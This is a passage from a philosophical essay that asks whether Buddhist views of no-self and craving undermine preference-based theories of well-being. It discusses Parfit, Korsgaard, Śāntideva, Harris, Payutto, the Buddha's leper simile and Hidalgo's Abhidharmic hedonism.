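This led Parfit to a stronger case for paternalism, by which he meant forcing people to act in their own interests. A smoker can tell people who try to stop him that his irrationality is his own affair. Parfit thought this reply had some force, since we do not think we have a general right to stop people from acting irrationally. But we do think we may stop them from doing serious wrong. He concluded that if great imprudence is seriously wrong, we should prevent it, even by coercion. He applied this only to great harm that people do themselves for no good reason. He also accepted that two familiar objections to paternalism still apply: it is better if people learn from their own mistakes, and outsiders find it harder to know that these are mistakes.

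Parfit gives us good reason to doubt that every part of a person's future is equally theirs, and so theirs to do with as they like. It does not follow that somebody else should decide. The boy may have only weak connections to the man he will be at sixty-five, but a government official has none. The boy is more like a parent, who makes most decisions for a child and loses that authority only through serious neglect or abuse.

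### The Nineteenth Century Russian

In another of Parfit's examples, the earlier self seems to have the better claim. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his "corrupted later self". In middle age he loses his ideals and asks for her consent.

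Normally, someone to whom we have made a promise can release us from it. Parfit compared the husband with a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. The husband's case differs from that of a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. The friend can refuse him later because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, but the husband may be thinking clearly in middle age.

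The wife can still consider herself bound if she thinks she made her promise to someone else, the young man she married. Her promise would then be like a promise to a dying friend to look after his children, because nobody is left who can cancel it. Parfit found this way of thinking natural. He thought the wife could describe her husband's life, and her own feelings about him, more accurately by dividing his life between two successive selves, much as historians divide Russia's history between the Empire and the Soviet Union.

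Weak connections between a person's earlier and later selves are a reason to protect the later self in the smoker's case and the earlier self in the Russian's, so they cannot by themselves determine whose preference should win. They do cast doubt on the usual assumption that a person's latest preference counts as the preference of the whole person. The Russian's case also has a difficulty that the smoker's lacks, because if the middle-aged man is like a different person, the young man signed away someone else's property. His wife may owe the young man loyalty, but that does not settle who should have the land. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues more generally that the example is more complicated than Parfit thought and that living in his world might be far harder than he allowed.

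Parfit admitted there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins. Nobody would be convinced by a man who robbed a bank this morning and now says only his past self did it. The wife's belief is sincere, but her husband may be just as sincere in thinking he has simply grown up.

### Korsgaard's reply to Parfit

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, the Kantian philosopher Korsgaard objects that Parfit moves from "is" to "ought" without justification. Even if Parfit is right that no deep fact makes a future person me, I still have to decide whether to treat her reasons as mine, and metaphysics does not obviously settle that.

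Korsgaard thinks that people have to act as single agents for practical reasons. A person has many conflicting motives but only one body to act with. After surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain, one patient reached to hug his wife with one hand while his other hand fended her off. If the two halves could never coordinate, neither would get anything done. When people deliberate, they also have to think of themselves as choosing among their desires, not as waiting to see which desire wins.

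The same need extends over time because careers, friendships and families take years. Someone who chooses a career already identifies with the person who will pursue it. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." She compares a person to a state. A nation becomes a state when its citizens adopt ways of resolving conflicts and planning together, and nobody has to suppose that the state is a further thing behind them.

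A Buddhist can accept nearly all of Korsgaard's argument. It justifies the conventional person differently from Siderits, since to act we would need to think of ourselves as persons even if doing so did nothing to reduce pain. It also restores much of a person's authority over her future, because a student could not train as a surgeon if she could not commit her later self to anything. But this authority extends only about as far as her plans. The boy who smokes may have plans for when he is thirty but none for old age, so the argument gives him less reason to identify with the man who will be ill than with himself at thirty.

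Korsgaard also suggests a better way to think about the Russian. On her view, people can change drastically and remain themselves if they bring the change about, but changes imposed from outside threaten their identity. If the husband thought hard about socialism and rejected it, he is still the agent his wife made the promise to, and he can release her. If a surgeon had removed his convictions, she would have good reason to keep her promise. Most likely, years of comfort wore his ideals away, which is harder to classify. Korsgaard acknowledges the same difficulty with people who change drastically after a tragedy.

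### Śāntideva on other people's suffering

Parfit compared a person's relation to her distant future with her relation to other people and concluded that she should treat her future self better. Śāntideva used a similar comparison to argue that she should treat other people better. The argument comes in verses 90–103 of the eighth chapter of his *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a guide to the bodhisattva's way of life:

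1. Other people's suffering is like mine, because each of us finds our own hard to bear (verses 90–96).
2. Their suffering does not hurt me, but neither does the suffering of my future body, which I protect anyway, although it is a mistake to think "that is me then" (97–98).
3. A series of events or a collection of parts is unreal, as an army is, so there is nobody to whom suffering ultimately belongs (101).
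4. Ownerless sufferings do not differ in whose they are, so if we should relieve any of them simply because it is suffering, we should relieve them all (102).
5. Everyone agrees that we should relieve suffering (103).
6. Therefore we should relieve all suffering, and I have no reason to put my own first.

Priest and colleagues find the early steps of Śāntideva's argument weak. Śāntideva says that people should protect one another as a hand protects a foot, although it does not feel the foot's pain. But a hand and a foot are parts of one working body, and people are not obviously parts of anything similar. His comparison between concern for others and concern for one's future body overlooks a causal difference. If I drink too much tonight, my future self will have the hangover, which gives me a reason for prudence that does not apply to strangers.

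The argument therefore depends on the third and fourth steps. Prajñākaramati, an Indian commentator, considered the objection that each person belongs to a single series, which links her only to her own future. He answered that "series" is only a convenient name for many moments.

An editor seems to have added these verses, which say that suffering has no owner, at a later date, along with more language about meditation. In an older, shorter version of the text, the bodhisattva learns to identify with other beings as parts of one world. Priest and colleagues point out that the two ideas may be inconsistent, since identifying with other beings enlarges the self, while denying that suffering has an owner removes it.

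Either way, the argument combines everyone's interests without dismissing any of them. Śāntideva says that suffering matters wherever it occurs, even though nobody owns it. He would not have said the same about frustrated cravings, but someone who thinks that satisfying preferences is good can substitute that for relieving suffering in his argument. The result is a preference utilitarianism that adds up satisfied preferences regardless of whose they are.

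When the weights are equal, Harsanyi's total W stays the same if two people exchange fortunes, so that U₁ takes the value of U₂ and U₂ that of U₁. But Harsanyi still needs persons to say what the preferences are. Each U represents one person's consistent ranking of whole states of society, and momentary wants include no such ranking. An addict may want a dose at eight o'clock and want to be free of the drug at nine. If we add up such wants one at a time, the pleasureless drug that Parfit imagined counts as improving the world a little every morning, because it satisfies the craving it creates. To avoid this, a preference utilitarian has to treat the wants as belonging to one conventional person and ask what that person prefers overall.

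Parfit thought his view of persons gave utilitarianism some support. Critics such as John Rawls had objected that utilitarians treat humanity as one enormous person, whose losses in one place can be made up by gains in another. Parfit replied that a utilitarian need not merge people together and can instead think each life is less unified than we suppose, which would make the separation between lives less deep too.

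Parfit saw that his view of personal identity could also count against utilitarianism. Suppose we can impose a hardship on a child to produce a greater benefit, either for the child in adult life or for his younger brother. Most people think this is unfair only if the brother benefits. If the child has only weak connections to his adult self, it may be unfair in both cases, and we should apply principles of fairness within lives as well as between them. Parfit's view therefore gives these principles a wider scope. He thought it also gives them less weight, and that the utilitarian would be right to ignore them only if they had no weight at all.

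### Does no-self require altruism?

Paul Williams made the best-known attack on Śāntideva's argument in *Altruism and Reality* (1998). According to Harris, Williams held that a person can be selfish as long as she can distinguish herself from other people in any way. The everyday distinction between "me and Archibald" is enough, and people can draw it without believing in a permanent self. So Śāntideva would have to deny that even conventional persons exist, which would leave no bodhisattvas and nobody for them to save. Williams concluded that Śāntideva had destroyed the bodhisattva path. Wetlesen notes in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?* (2002) that Williams conceded Śāntideva might have avoided this result by treating the conventional person as irreducible to its parts.

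Harris thinks Williams reads Śāntideva uncharitably, because Śāntideva gives advice to conventional persons throughout the book. It is fairer to read the passage as an argument against discrimination. Someone who favours herself must identify a relevant difference between herself and others, and a merely conventional difference may not be enough.

But Harris finds a dilemma in this version too. If conventional identity is important enough to give me a reason to prevent my own future pain, it also gives me a reason to put that pain first. If it is not important enough, I may have no reason to care about anybody's future pain, including my own. Śāntideva replies that everyone agrees suffering should be relieved, but Harris points out that most people also agree they may give themselves some priority. Both opinions may depend on a belief in lasting persons, and Śāntideva cannot use no-self to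 reject only the second. Harris imagines a world in which suffering occurs only in mental flashes unconnected to any other experience, and he has no sense of whether anyone ought to prevent it.

Some readers think Śāntideva needs no metaphysics here. The fifteenth-century Tibetan commentator Gyaltsab took him to be asking what could justify self-interest, given that everyone dislikes suffering equally. Setiya criticizes a similar argument by the writer Robert Wright, who says that it can't be true that everybody is more important than everybody else. An egoist can avoid that claim by saying that each person should pursue their own good, which is coherent even if it is unattractive.

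Harris concludes that realizing no-self can help someone already committed to altruism by removing an obstacle to caring about others equally, but that it gives nobody a reason to make that commitment. He suggests that the verses may be meditation exercises rather than a proof. A bodhisattva who notices selfishness can reflect that persons are unreal, and one who starts to feel indifferent can think about the suffering of conventional beings.

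His dilemma applies to preferences as well. If the connections within a life matter enough to make a person's long-term preferences worth satisfying, they probably matter enough to give her a special say in how that life goes. If they matter too little for that, it is hard to see why anyone should care whether a plan she made ten years ago succeeds. A middle position gives her some priority in decisions about her own life, but not an absolute claim to it. This is close to what most people believe, and Śāntideva's argument does not refute it.

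### Can anyone act without a self?

A right to decide is useless to someone who cannot act. Brent (2018), in *Confessions of a Deluded Westerner*, argues that this would be everyone's situation if Buddhists were right about the self:

1. An action is intentional only if an agent controls it.
2. If persons are only series of events, earlier events cause every intention, and nobody controls those events either.
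3. Therefore nobody controls anything.
4. Therefore there are no intentional actions, and nobody can set out on the Buddhist path.

Brent thinks the self is a living human being who lasts through changes in her body and mind, as a house lasts when its owners replace the roof. He does not believe in an eternal soul, and Buddhists never denied that human beings exist in the everyday sense. But he also holds that a human being is not the same thing as the events that make up her life, even taken together, and that she must start and control her actions herself, because otherwise everything she did would be like a startled jump at a loud noise.

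Chadha and Nichols, in *Self-Control without a Self*, show how a Buddhist could answer him. They base their model on a Buddhist account of attention, in which the most forceful impression captures attention without anyone choosing it, just as the first runner over the line wins a race without a referee's permission. In their model, self-control works similarly. When a novice monk resists the temptation to visit his lover, his desire to keep his vows is stronger than his desire to see her, and no separate self intervenes.

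The psychologist Roy Baumeister thought he had evidence for such a self. In his experiments, people who used self-control on one task, such as suppressing thoughts of white bears, did worse on a second, such as persisting with unsolvable anagrams. He inferred that an executive self had used up a limited supply of willpower. Veronika Job and her colleagues later found this effect only in people who believed that willpower runs out. In a subsequent study, Indian participants did better on the second task after exerting themselves on the first. Beliefs about willpower might therefore explain the original results without an executive self.

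Brent could say that when one desire overrides another, this is still just something that happens. That is true of a single case, but control may consist in a longer pattern. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room even though each of its movements has a prior cause and there is no controller inside it. People are far more complicated and also respond to reasons. The monk would act differently if he learned that his lover was ill and needed help, whereas someone who jumps at a noise would jump whatever she believed. On the view some call ego-less agency, acting requires this responsiveness and a point of view on the world, but no autonomous self above the aggregates.

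This account also corrects Korsgaard's claim that when we deliberate, it is as if something over and above all our desires chooses among them. We can step back from any one desire or commitment and ask whether to keep it, but we judge it by other things we value, so we never step back from all of them at once. The young Russian can question his socialism in the light of his loyalty to his family, or the reverse, without needing a self that has no values of its own.

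Chadha and Nichols add a condition that a preference theorist should reject, which is that an episode counts as self-control only if the winning desire agrees with Buddhist values. Patience overcoming anger therefore counts, but the reverse does not, however firmly the person stands by his anger. They say the account is less parochial than it sounds, because Stoics and Hindu sages also condemned anger. But if we let people decide for themselves only when they have self-control in this sense, we have already assumed a view of which desires are good. We can answer Brent with the first half of their account, which doesn't need this condition.

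### What is left of preference sovereignty?

Of the three arguments, only the ownership argument is an objection to using preferences as the standard for what is good. It fails because wants still occur without a self, and people in the conventional sense can still get what they want or fail to get it.

Parfit's argument limits the authority of someone's present preferences to justify harming her distant future self. It also weakens those preferences as evidence, since what a boy of fifteen wants tells us little about what he will want at sixty-five. But preferences can still be the criterion of what is good for a person, because the older man's preferences could themselves be the reason for stopping the boy from smoking.

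If Śāntideva's argument succeeded, it would also undermine a person's authority over her own life. Her wishes about it would get no extra weight from the fact that the life is hers, and enough strong opposing wishes could outweigh them. Adding up everyone's preferences, as Harsanyi does, has the same result unless the sum leaves out preferences about how other people live. Preferences could still be what makes an outcome good, but no individual would have the final say over anything.

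Because the argument fails, a conventional person keeps a special say in her own life. She usually knows more about her circumstances than others, she is better placed to act on what she knows, and she could not carry out long plans if others kept changing them. These reasons are weaker when she is badly informed or when her decision mostly affects a later self with few connections to her. If she had a permanent self, she could claim equal authority over every part of her life. Either way, she need not doubt that getting what she wants is good for her, unless the Buddhists are also right about craving.

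## Why is getting what one craves not the good, on the Buddhist view?

Buddhists hold that craving is itself a kind of discomfort. Getting what one craves removes the discomfort for a while, and then the craving returns, often stronger. On this view, someone who gets everything she craves mostly gets relief from a condition she would be better off without.

### From contact to craving

In *The Great Causes Discourse*, the Buddha traces dukkha back through a chain of conditions. Part of the chain begins with contact, the meeting of a sense, an object and awareness of that object. Contact gives rise to pleasant, painful or neutral feeling. Feeling gives rise to craving, and craving to clinging. Clinging leads to "becoming", the continued existence that brings another birth, and with it ageing and death.

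Suppose a man visits a friend's new house. He sees the kitchen (contact), and the sight pleases him (feeling). He wants one like it (craving). On the way home he thinks of it as the kitchen he ought to have, and his own, which was fine that morning, now seems shabby (clinging). He then spends months doing extra work to pay for a new one.

The Thai monk Payutto explains in *Buddhist Economics* that craving follows feeling automatically. A pleasant feeling produces a wish to hold on to it, an unpleasant feeling produces a wish to escape or destroy it, and a neutral feeling produces a subtle attachment. But people can interrupt this reaction by reflecting on it.

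The Buddha tests each link by asking whether the later condition would occur if the earlier one were completely absent. This makes feeling necessary for craving but not sufficient. Harris uses the example of the apple to show that awakened people still feel pleasure, but without the ignorance that turns it into craving.

Craving depends on a belief in a self, and each round of craving strengthens that belief. Things catch a person's attention because they seem good or bad for her, and she craves or avoids them accordingly. Once she clings to something, she thinks of it as hers, and every "my" points to an "I", as Fink (2013) puts it in *Better to Be a Renunciant*. The Buddha includes doctrines of the self among the things people cling to, along with sense pleasures, views, and rules and practices.

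The Buddha describes a second sequence, from craving to conflict. People who crave things look for them, acquire them, assess them and grow attached to them. They become possessive and stingy, and end up defending what they have with sticks, knives and lies. A preference theorist might stop at acquisition, which comes early in the sequence, because the man now has the kitchen he wanted. The Buddha also considers what follows, when the man worries about scratches and shouts at his children for leaving hot pans on the worktop.

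### Three kinds of craving and three kinds of dukkha

In his first discourse, *Setting the Wheel of Dhamma in Motion*, the Buddha names three kinds of craving. Craving for sensuality is the wish for pleasant sights, sounds, tastes and other experiences. Craving for existence is the wish to go on being or to become somebody, and it can lead people to fight over holy ground in the hope of a place in heaven. Craving for non-existence is the wish to be rid of oneself or one's situation, as when someone drinks until he passes out. A person who hates her own desires and wants to destroy them may therefore still be craving. The Buddha rejects both indulgence and self-torture in the same discourse, so he is not advising people to keep their desires and frustrate them.

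Satisfying a desire removes the ordinary pain of frustration, but not the suffering of change or conditioned suffering, the other two kinds of dukkha. According to a note in Dhamma.gift's *Saṁyutta Nikāya*, conditioned suffering extends to everything that depends on causes, because all such things are "oppressed by rise and fall".

Harris illustrates all three with a friend who will not leave an abusive partner. We might remind her how terrible particular incidents were, and add that the good periods always end in more abuse. If she says the good periods are still worth it, we can reply that she cannot really enjoy them while she waits for the next attack.

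Harris also finds two complaints about pleasure in Buddhist texts. One is that the objects of desire are hard to get and do not last. In the poet Aśvaghoṣa's life of the Buddha, the young prince turns away from a roomful of courtesans but says that he would enjoy them if there were no old age, disease or death. Bhaddiya, a former king who had become a monk, used to repeat "what bliss" as he meditated. He explained that as king he had constantly feared for his wealth despite his guards. Harris remarks that Bhaddiya might have slept soundly if invincible magical golems had protected his wealth. A sufficiently rich and secure future could largely answer this complaint.

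The other complaint is about the mind that desires, so improving the world would not answer it. Aśvaghoṣa compares a man full of desires to a fire that no amount of firewood can satisfy. Harris infers that a roomful of women whose beauty never faded would be the worst torment for such a man. He explains that craving always seeks something permanent, so people feel a subtle dissatisfaction even while they are enjoying themselves. This fairly describes wanting to be young, admired or safe, but it is hard to believe of every desire. Someone who wants to hear a song, for example, doesn't usually want it to go on for ever.

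### Three faults in trying to get what one wants

Most people try to get what they want and avoid what they don't want. Buddhists find three faults in this strategy.

Getting what one craves does not bring the lasting ease that people hope for. Payutto retells the story of King Mandhātu, who spent 84,000 years each as prince, heir and emperor, and then grew bored. A magic wheel took him to a heaven, which its rulers gave him, and later to a better one, where the god Indra gave him half the kingdom. Thirty-six Indras reigned in turn before Mandhātu decided that half was not enough. He plotted to kill the reigning Indra, but no human being can kill a god. He began to age, fell to earth and admitted as he was dying that his desires were still unfulfilled.

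Getting what one craves also tends to produce more dukkha than satisfaction in the long run. Pleasures are brief, people work and worry to get them, and even the luckiest person knows that she and everyone she loves will die. Śāntideva compared the pursuit of sense pleasure to licking honey off the edge of a razor.

Finally, getting what one craves changes what happens to a person, but Buddhists think that how well a life goes depends mainly on how the person responds to what happens. A needle hurts everyone who has a blood test, but some patients dread it and others watch with interest. If the dread is what makes the test bad, the good consists in meeting events without craving, aversion or delusion. Getting what one wants only removes an occasion for craving or aversion, and only for a while.

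A preference theorist can agree that chasing desires brings little ease and much dukkha, and would conclude that people should find a better way to satisfy their preferences. Only the claim that desires aim at the wrong thing threatens preferences as a criterion. In its pure form that claim goes too far, because it implies that hunger is harmless to anyone with the right attitude. The Buddha did not treat hunger as harmless. In a story Payutto tells, he walked about 48 kilometres to teach a poor peasant, who arrived exhausted and hungry after searching for a lost cow. The Buddha had the city elders feed the man before teaching him, and later told his monks that people in pain cannot understand the teaching.

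### The leper and the fire

In *To Māgaṇḍiya*, the Buddha gives a better argument that getting what one craves is not the good. Māgaṇḍiya, a wandering ascetic, calls him a "destroyer of growth" because he teaches people to restrain their senses. The Buddha answers that he once had three palaces, one for each season, and spent the four months of the rains in one of them, entertained by minstrels. He says he does not envy people who still enjoy such things, because he has found a greater delight that does not depend on them.

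He then asks Māgaṇḍiya to imagine a leper who picks off his scabs and burns his sores over a pit of glowing embers. Burning makes the sores fouler, but they itch, and he gets a little enjoyment from it. His friends take him to a doctor, who cures him. If two strong men now dragged him to the pit, he would twist and struggle to get away. The Buddha asks whether the fire has only now become painful. Māgaṇḍiya says that it always was, but that the disease had impaired the man's faculties and given him a "skewed perception" of it as pleasant. According to the Buddha, people who crave sense pleasures are in the same condition. The argument can be put like this:

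1. The leper wants the fire only because he is ill.
2. The fire relieves his itching but makes his illness worse.
3. Once he is well, he does not want the fire and loses nothing by going without it.
4. So the fire was good for him only as relief, and health is better than any amount of relief.
5. Craving for sense pleasures is like the leper's illness.
6. Therefore satisfying this craving is good at most as relief, and freedom from it is better.

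The leper argument is about the value of relief as well as about ignorance. An informed-preference theorist might say that the leper doesn't know what the fire is doing to him. But even if a doctor has told him exactly how the embers affect his sores, and that healthy people hate the embers, the sores still itch. If he has no hope of a cure, he may reasonably prefer an hour of relief to an hour of itching. That preference is well informed, but it still comes from a disease, and satisfying it only brings him part of the way to where a healthy person already is.

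The Buddha uses a different comparison for ignorance. A man blind from birth hears that white cloth is beautiful, and a swindler gives him an oily rag and tells him it is white. He is delighted with it until a doctor restores his sight. Any preference theorist can explain why the blind man was badly off, because he wanted white cloth and did not get it. That explanation does not apply to the leper, who wanted fire and got it.

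On Harris's stronger reading of the leper simile, the leper's pleasure is itself a kind of suffering, rather than something good in itself but outweighed by the infection. Māgaṇḍiya's remark that the fire was always painful supports this reading. Still, it is odd to tell a man that a sensation he enjoys is really painful, and the Buddha himself grants that the leper gets some enjoyment. The argument works without Harris's claim, since relief can be truly pleasant and still be worth less than not needing it.

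Fink generalizes the point about relief. He argues that someone who fails to satisfy a desire would have been better off without it. If she satisfies it, she only gets rid of the feeling that something was missing, so she is no better off than if she had never had the desire. Fink considers the objection that hungry people enjoy food more, which is why Diogenes, a Greek philosopher, is said to have prolonged his hunger. He answers that nobody should hit his hand with a hammer to enjoy the pain stopping. He adds that food is pleasant in its own right, and people can enjoy it without craving it first.

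Fink's argument works for cigarettes but not for every desire. He assumes that the pleasure of relief never exceeds the discomfort before it, yet many people enjoy being a little hungry when they know dinner is coming. He also defines desire as a sense that something is missing, so he has shown at most that people are better off without craving.

The simile of the leper also has a gap, because it assumes that craving is like a disease. A grown woman would not want to spend an afternoon playing with the dolls she loved at six, but this does not show that playing with them did her no good. The Buddha asks Māgaṇḍiya whether he has ever heard of a king who enjoyed his pleasures without giving up craving and was free from thirst. Māgaṇḍiya has not, but he could hardly have answered otherwise, since a king who still craves is by definition not free from thirst. The Buddha also needs the claim that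 indulgence does not cure craving, which is partly a question for psychology.

### What the analysis of suffering rules out

Harris argues that Buddhists can defend their view of a good life without a complete theory of well-being, because their analysis of suffering limits what any acceptable theory can count as good. A Buddhist hedonist would value only mental states free of craving. A Buddhist objective list would consist mainly of the virtues that lead to liberation. A Buddhist desire theorist would exclude desires that come from mistaking passing things for lasting ones, which would probably leave the wish to become an arhat or a bodhisattva. On all three theories, a homeless monk has a better life than a prosperous householder.

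Much of the Buddhist argument depends on the insecurity of conditioned things. Harris accepts that long friendships, care for one's children and an evening at the theatre do not obviously provoke the kind of lust the texts describe. A Buddhist can answer that they tie people to a way of life in which suffering keeps coming back. On this view, a high salary that lets a man look after his children makes a miserable job worse for him, because it keeps him there. This argument is strongest for people who believe in rebirth, since they think the alternative to awakening is an endless series of such lives. Someone who expects to live only once could accept that friendship exposes her to grief and still think it worthwhile.

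### Craving and chanda

Payutto distinguishes craving from chanda, a kind of wanting that an awakened person can still have. If all wanting were craving, such a person would have no motive to do anything, and the Buddha could not have gone on his daily alms round. Craving aims at pleasant feeling, depends on ignorance and leads people to seek things that supply the feeling. Chanda aims at well-being, comes from intelligent reflection and leads to effort. Most people have both when they eat, since they want the taste and also want to be well nourished, although they may not notice the second desire. Payutto says the desire for well-being has a limit but the desire for pleasure has none, so people who eat for taste often eat until they feel ill.

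Payutto applies this distinction to consumer demand. Economists hold that demand determines the value of goods. Payutto divides this value into true value, which is a product's ability to meet the need for well-being, and artificial value, which is its ability to satisfy craving. A luxury car may do the same job as a cheaper one, with its higher price due largely to artificial value, which advertisers promote. A bottle of whiskey and a Chinese dinner may cost the same, but the whiskey can lead to illness, crime and car crashes. Economists usually look no further than whether the customer is satisfied. Payutto counts consumption as successful only if it makes her better off, and sometimes she does best not to consume. Some Buddhist laypeople, for example, skip the evening meal on certain days because meditating is easier on an empty stomach.

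This would be hard to build into economic theory. *Buddhist household theory*, by an economist who is agnostic about whether Buddhist economics can be a serious subject, tries to translate Payutto's ideas into the theory of household choice. One obstacle is that the same purchase can come from either kind of desire. A man may buy running shoes because he wants to be fit or because he wants to look fit, and the shop records the same sale either way.

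Payutto's distinction also counts against using preferences as the criterion of the good. He defines chanda as the desire for what is truly beneficial, so we have to know what is beneficial before we can tell whether a desire is chanda. So even a wholesome preference does not make its object good. It is at best evidence that the object is good, because wise people tend to want what is good for them.

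The early texts do not always distinguish kinds of desire as neatly as Payutto does. In *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, the monk Ānanda says that the aim of the holy life is to abandon desire, and that monks do this partly through concentration founded on desire. Uṇṇābha objects that nobody can abandon desire by means of desire, so the path would never end. Ānanda asks whether Uṇṇābha's desire to come to the monastery went away when he arrived, and Uṇṇābha agrees that it did. The Pali text in Reading Faithfully's *Saṁyutta Nikāya 51.15* uses the same word, *chanda*, for the desire that monks give up and the desire they use to do it. Ānanda's answer therefore depends on some desires ending when people fulfil them, not on a difference in vocabulary.

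### Which ordinary preferences survive?

Most ordinary preferences seem to mix craving with chanda. Payutto counts parents' satisfaction in giving to their children as chanda, because they want the children to be well and need nothing in return. Harris points out that the same parent may become angry when a child disobeys, or jealous of another parent whose child does better at school. The Buddhist criticism applies to the wish that the child reflect well on her parents, but not to the wish for the child's good. Similarly, a novelist may want both to write a good book and to be admired for it, and a campaigner for justice may want both to end a wrong and to see the wrongdoer suffer. Harsanyi would exclude the campaigner's malicious wish from his sum of preferences but include the novelist's vanity and the parent's pride.

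A preference about a particular person and a particular outcome is harder to divide. Fink says someone who gets good medical results would have been much better off if she had been indifferent to them, because her relief is small compared with her earlier worry. Few parents would accept this about their child's results. Fink also says people can act without attachment to their goals, as when someone sets out for a destination but walks for the sake of walking. A parent might then arrange the tests and want her child to be well, but not dread bad news. It is less clear whether she could do this and still love this child as she does now.

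Meditators disagree about how much wanting would remain without craving. Some experienced meditators say they have lost only the insistence that reality be different from what it is, and that their ordinary likes and preferences remain and may even become clearer. Some teachers who emphasize renunciation more want people to give up much of what we normally call desire too. Sceptics reply that people partly consist of their desires, so losing them would be a kind of death. One meditator who reports suffering less and being kinder concedes that people who want to change something specific in the world often benefit from the tension that meditation removes.

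The texts mostly support the stricter view, since monks gave up families and property, and Buddhist writers generally ranked laypeople below monks. The milder reports are more useful against a preference theorist, because they suggest that love, work and concern for justice could survive without craving. But these are self-reports, and someone whose desires have changed may be a poor judge of what she has lost.

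### Can preference theorists answer the argument?

Many people who crave something also wish that they didn't. This wish is a higher-order preference, meaning a preference about one's own preferences, and Harsanyi's addict who seeks treatment has one. A preference theorist can say that Buddhists have described a common preference of this kind, and that satisfying it is already part of her theory. The wish for awakening is a good example, since by Ānanda's account the wish goes away once a monk has attained awakening.

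This reply works for everyone who wants to be free of craving, and it shows that a preference theorist need not approve of the leper's fire. But it makes freedom from craving good only for people who want it. Mandhātu asked for the other half of heaven, not for freedom from craving. The leper in the simile does not ask for a cure either, since his friends take him to the doctor. Even if he had grown so used to the embers that he sincerely preferred to stay ill, curing him would seem to do him good. The preference theorist could instead consult the cured man, who has known both conditions, but she would then be relying on preferences that the cure produced.

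Harris sees a similar difficulty for a Buddhist desire theory. The theory implies that if someone fully understood how frustrating worldly pursuits are and still wanted them, without any error in how the desire arose, she would benefit from getting them. Harris suggests that Buddhists could claim that no such person exists. The desire theory would then recommend the same lives as a theory on which freedom from dukkha is good in itself. The two would still disagree about whether people want this freedom because it is good or it is good because they want it.

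A preference theorist can also say that some desires are worth having even if they end in frustration. A woman who loves her husband for forty years and then grieves for him may not wish that she had never met him. Her marriage gave her far more than relief from a feeling that something was missing, so her case is a good answer to Fink's claim that a satisfied desire never leaves anyone better off than if she had never had it. It is also a good answer to the claim that desire brings more dukkha than satisfaction, at least for people whose lives have gone well. It does not defend the desire for cigarettes or for the leper's fire, which offer little except relief. A Buddhist can respond that the woman could have had the same forty years without clinging, and so without much of the grief. If so, that part of her grief came from craving and not from love. Neither side can show by argument alone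 whether such love without clinging is possible.

Finally, a preference theorist can object that Buddhists just value calm more than attachment. Freud preferred clear thinking to comfort, and a mother may prefer to fear for her son rather than love him calmly. Buddhists deny that this is a matter of taste, because they think attachment rests on mistaking passing things for lasting ones. But a mother can know that her son will die and still be attached to him. Buddhists would say that she knows this only in the abstract and still feels as if he will always be there. That may be true of most parents, but it is hard to believe of a mother whose son is dying. If she sees his condition clearly and remains attached, her attachment need not rest on a mistake. Buddhists would then need a positive account of the good to explain why a calmer love would be better for her.

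## If satisfied wants are not the good, what would make a future good?

Buddhists agree that awakening is the best thing that can happen to a person, but modern philosophers disagree about what makes it good. It could be the pleasure of an awakened mind, the end of dukkha, or a life of wisdom and virtue. These answers support much the same choices about how to live next year, but they differ more about the distant future. If only the end of dukkha matters, a universe with nobody in it might be as good as one full of awakened people.

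### Pleasure

Hidalgo, in *An Abhidharmic Theory of Welfare*, argues that Abhidharma philosophers ought to be hedonists. He starts from the basic elements that they regard as ultimately real, called *dharmas*, such as a patch of red or a feeling of warmth:

1. Only dharmas ultimately exist.
2. Something can be good in itself only if it ultimately exists.
3. So only dharmas can be good in themselves.
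4. The only dharma that is plausibly good in itself is pleasant feeling.
5. Therefore pleasure is the only thing that is good in itself.

Hidalgo defends the second premise by arguing that rejecting it would lead to circular reasoning. On his account, a statement is conventionally true if accepting it leads to successful practice. "My car exists" is conventionally true because people who talk this way can get their cars repaired. But practice is successful only if it makes lives go better, so we have to know what makes lives go better before we can say what is conventionally true. If the premise is right, it rules out most other theories of well-being. Friendship and virtue need persons, and a desire consists of a subject, a proposition and a relation between them, so a satisfied desire cannot be good in itself. Of the remaining dharmas, such as attention and perception, only pleasant feeling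 seems worth having for its own sake.

The circle appears only if we define conventional truth by its usefulness. Vasubandhu's test of breaking things up doesn't depend on anyone's welfare. Followers of Madhyamaka could not accept the second premise either, since they think nothing ultimately exists and would have to conclude that nothing is good. Hidalgo says that ancient Buddhists were not hedonists, and claims only that their metaphysics supports hedonism.

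Some early discourses do praise pleasure. In one, the Buddha says he can sit without moving or speaking for seven days and feel nothing but pleasure, and his listener agrees that the Buddha lives in greater pleasure than King Bimbisāra of Magadha. Hidalgo concludes that pleasure is good in itself and dangerous only because it usually leads to craving. Framarin and Harris suggest that Buddhists may instead count only certain pleasures as good, such as those of meditation and of rejoicing in other people's achievements.

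Hedonism has more trouble explaining final nirvana, which an awakened person enters at death. Pleasant feeling belongs to the aggregates, which all cease at that point. If pleasure is the only good, final nirvana contains nothing good, yet many Buddhist texts call nirvana the highest happiness. In a Pali discourse (AN 9.34), the monk Udāyī asks how there can be happiness where nothing is felt. Sāriputta, one of the Buddha's chief disciples, gives an answer that a hedonist could not, which is that the absence of feeling is itself the happiness.

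A hedonist might also think the best future is one in which everyone lives in experience machines. Hidalgo argues that Buddhists needn't find this absurd. People refuse the machine because they want to be real agents with admirable qualities, but on the Buddhist view there is no self to be such an agent, inside or outside the machine. They also want contact with reality, but ordinary experience is deceptive too, and someone in the machine could still discover that she has no self. Hidalgo's argument seems too hasty, because a person who exists only by convention can still really write a novel, and the machine would prevent her from writing it.

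### The end of dukkha

Breyer (2015) argues in *The Cessation of Suffering and Buddhist Axiology* that, at least for the Pali tradition, only the end of suffering is good in itself. He calls this the Nirodha View, after the Pali word for cessation. It fits well with Sāriputta's answer and with the Buddha's statement that he taught only dukkha and its ending.

But Buddhists could concentrate on ending dukkha without believing that ending it is the only good. Framarin and Harris imagine two doctors, one a hedonist and one a desire theorist, discussing how to treat a patient's pain. Both want to relieve it, and neither has any reason to bring up the theory of value. Buddhist texts often compare the Buddha to a doctor, so he may simply have been treating the most urgent problem.

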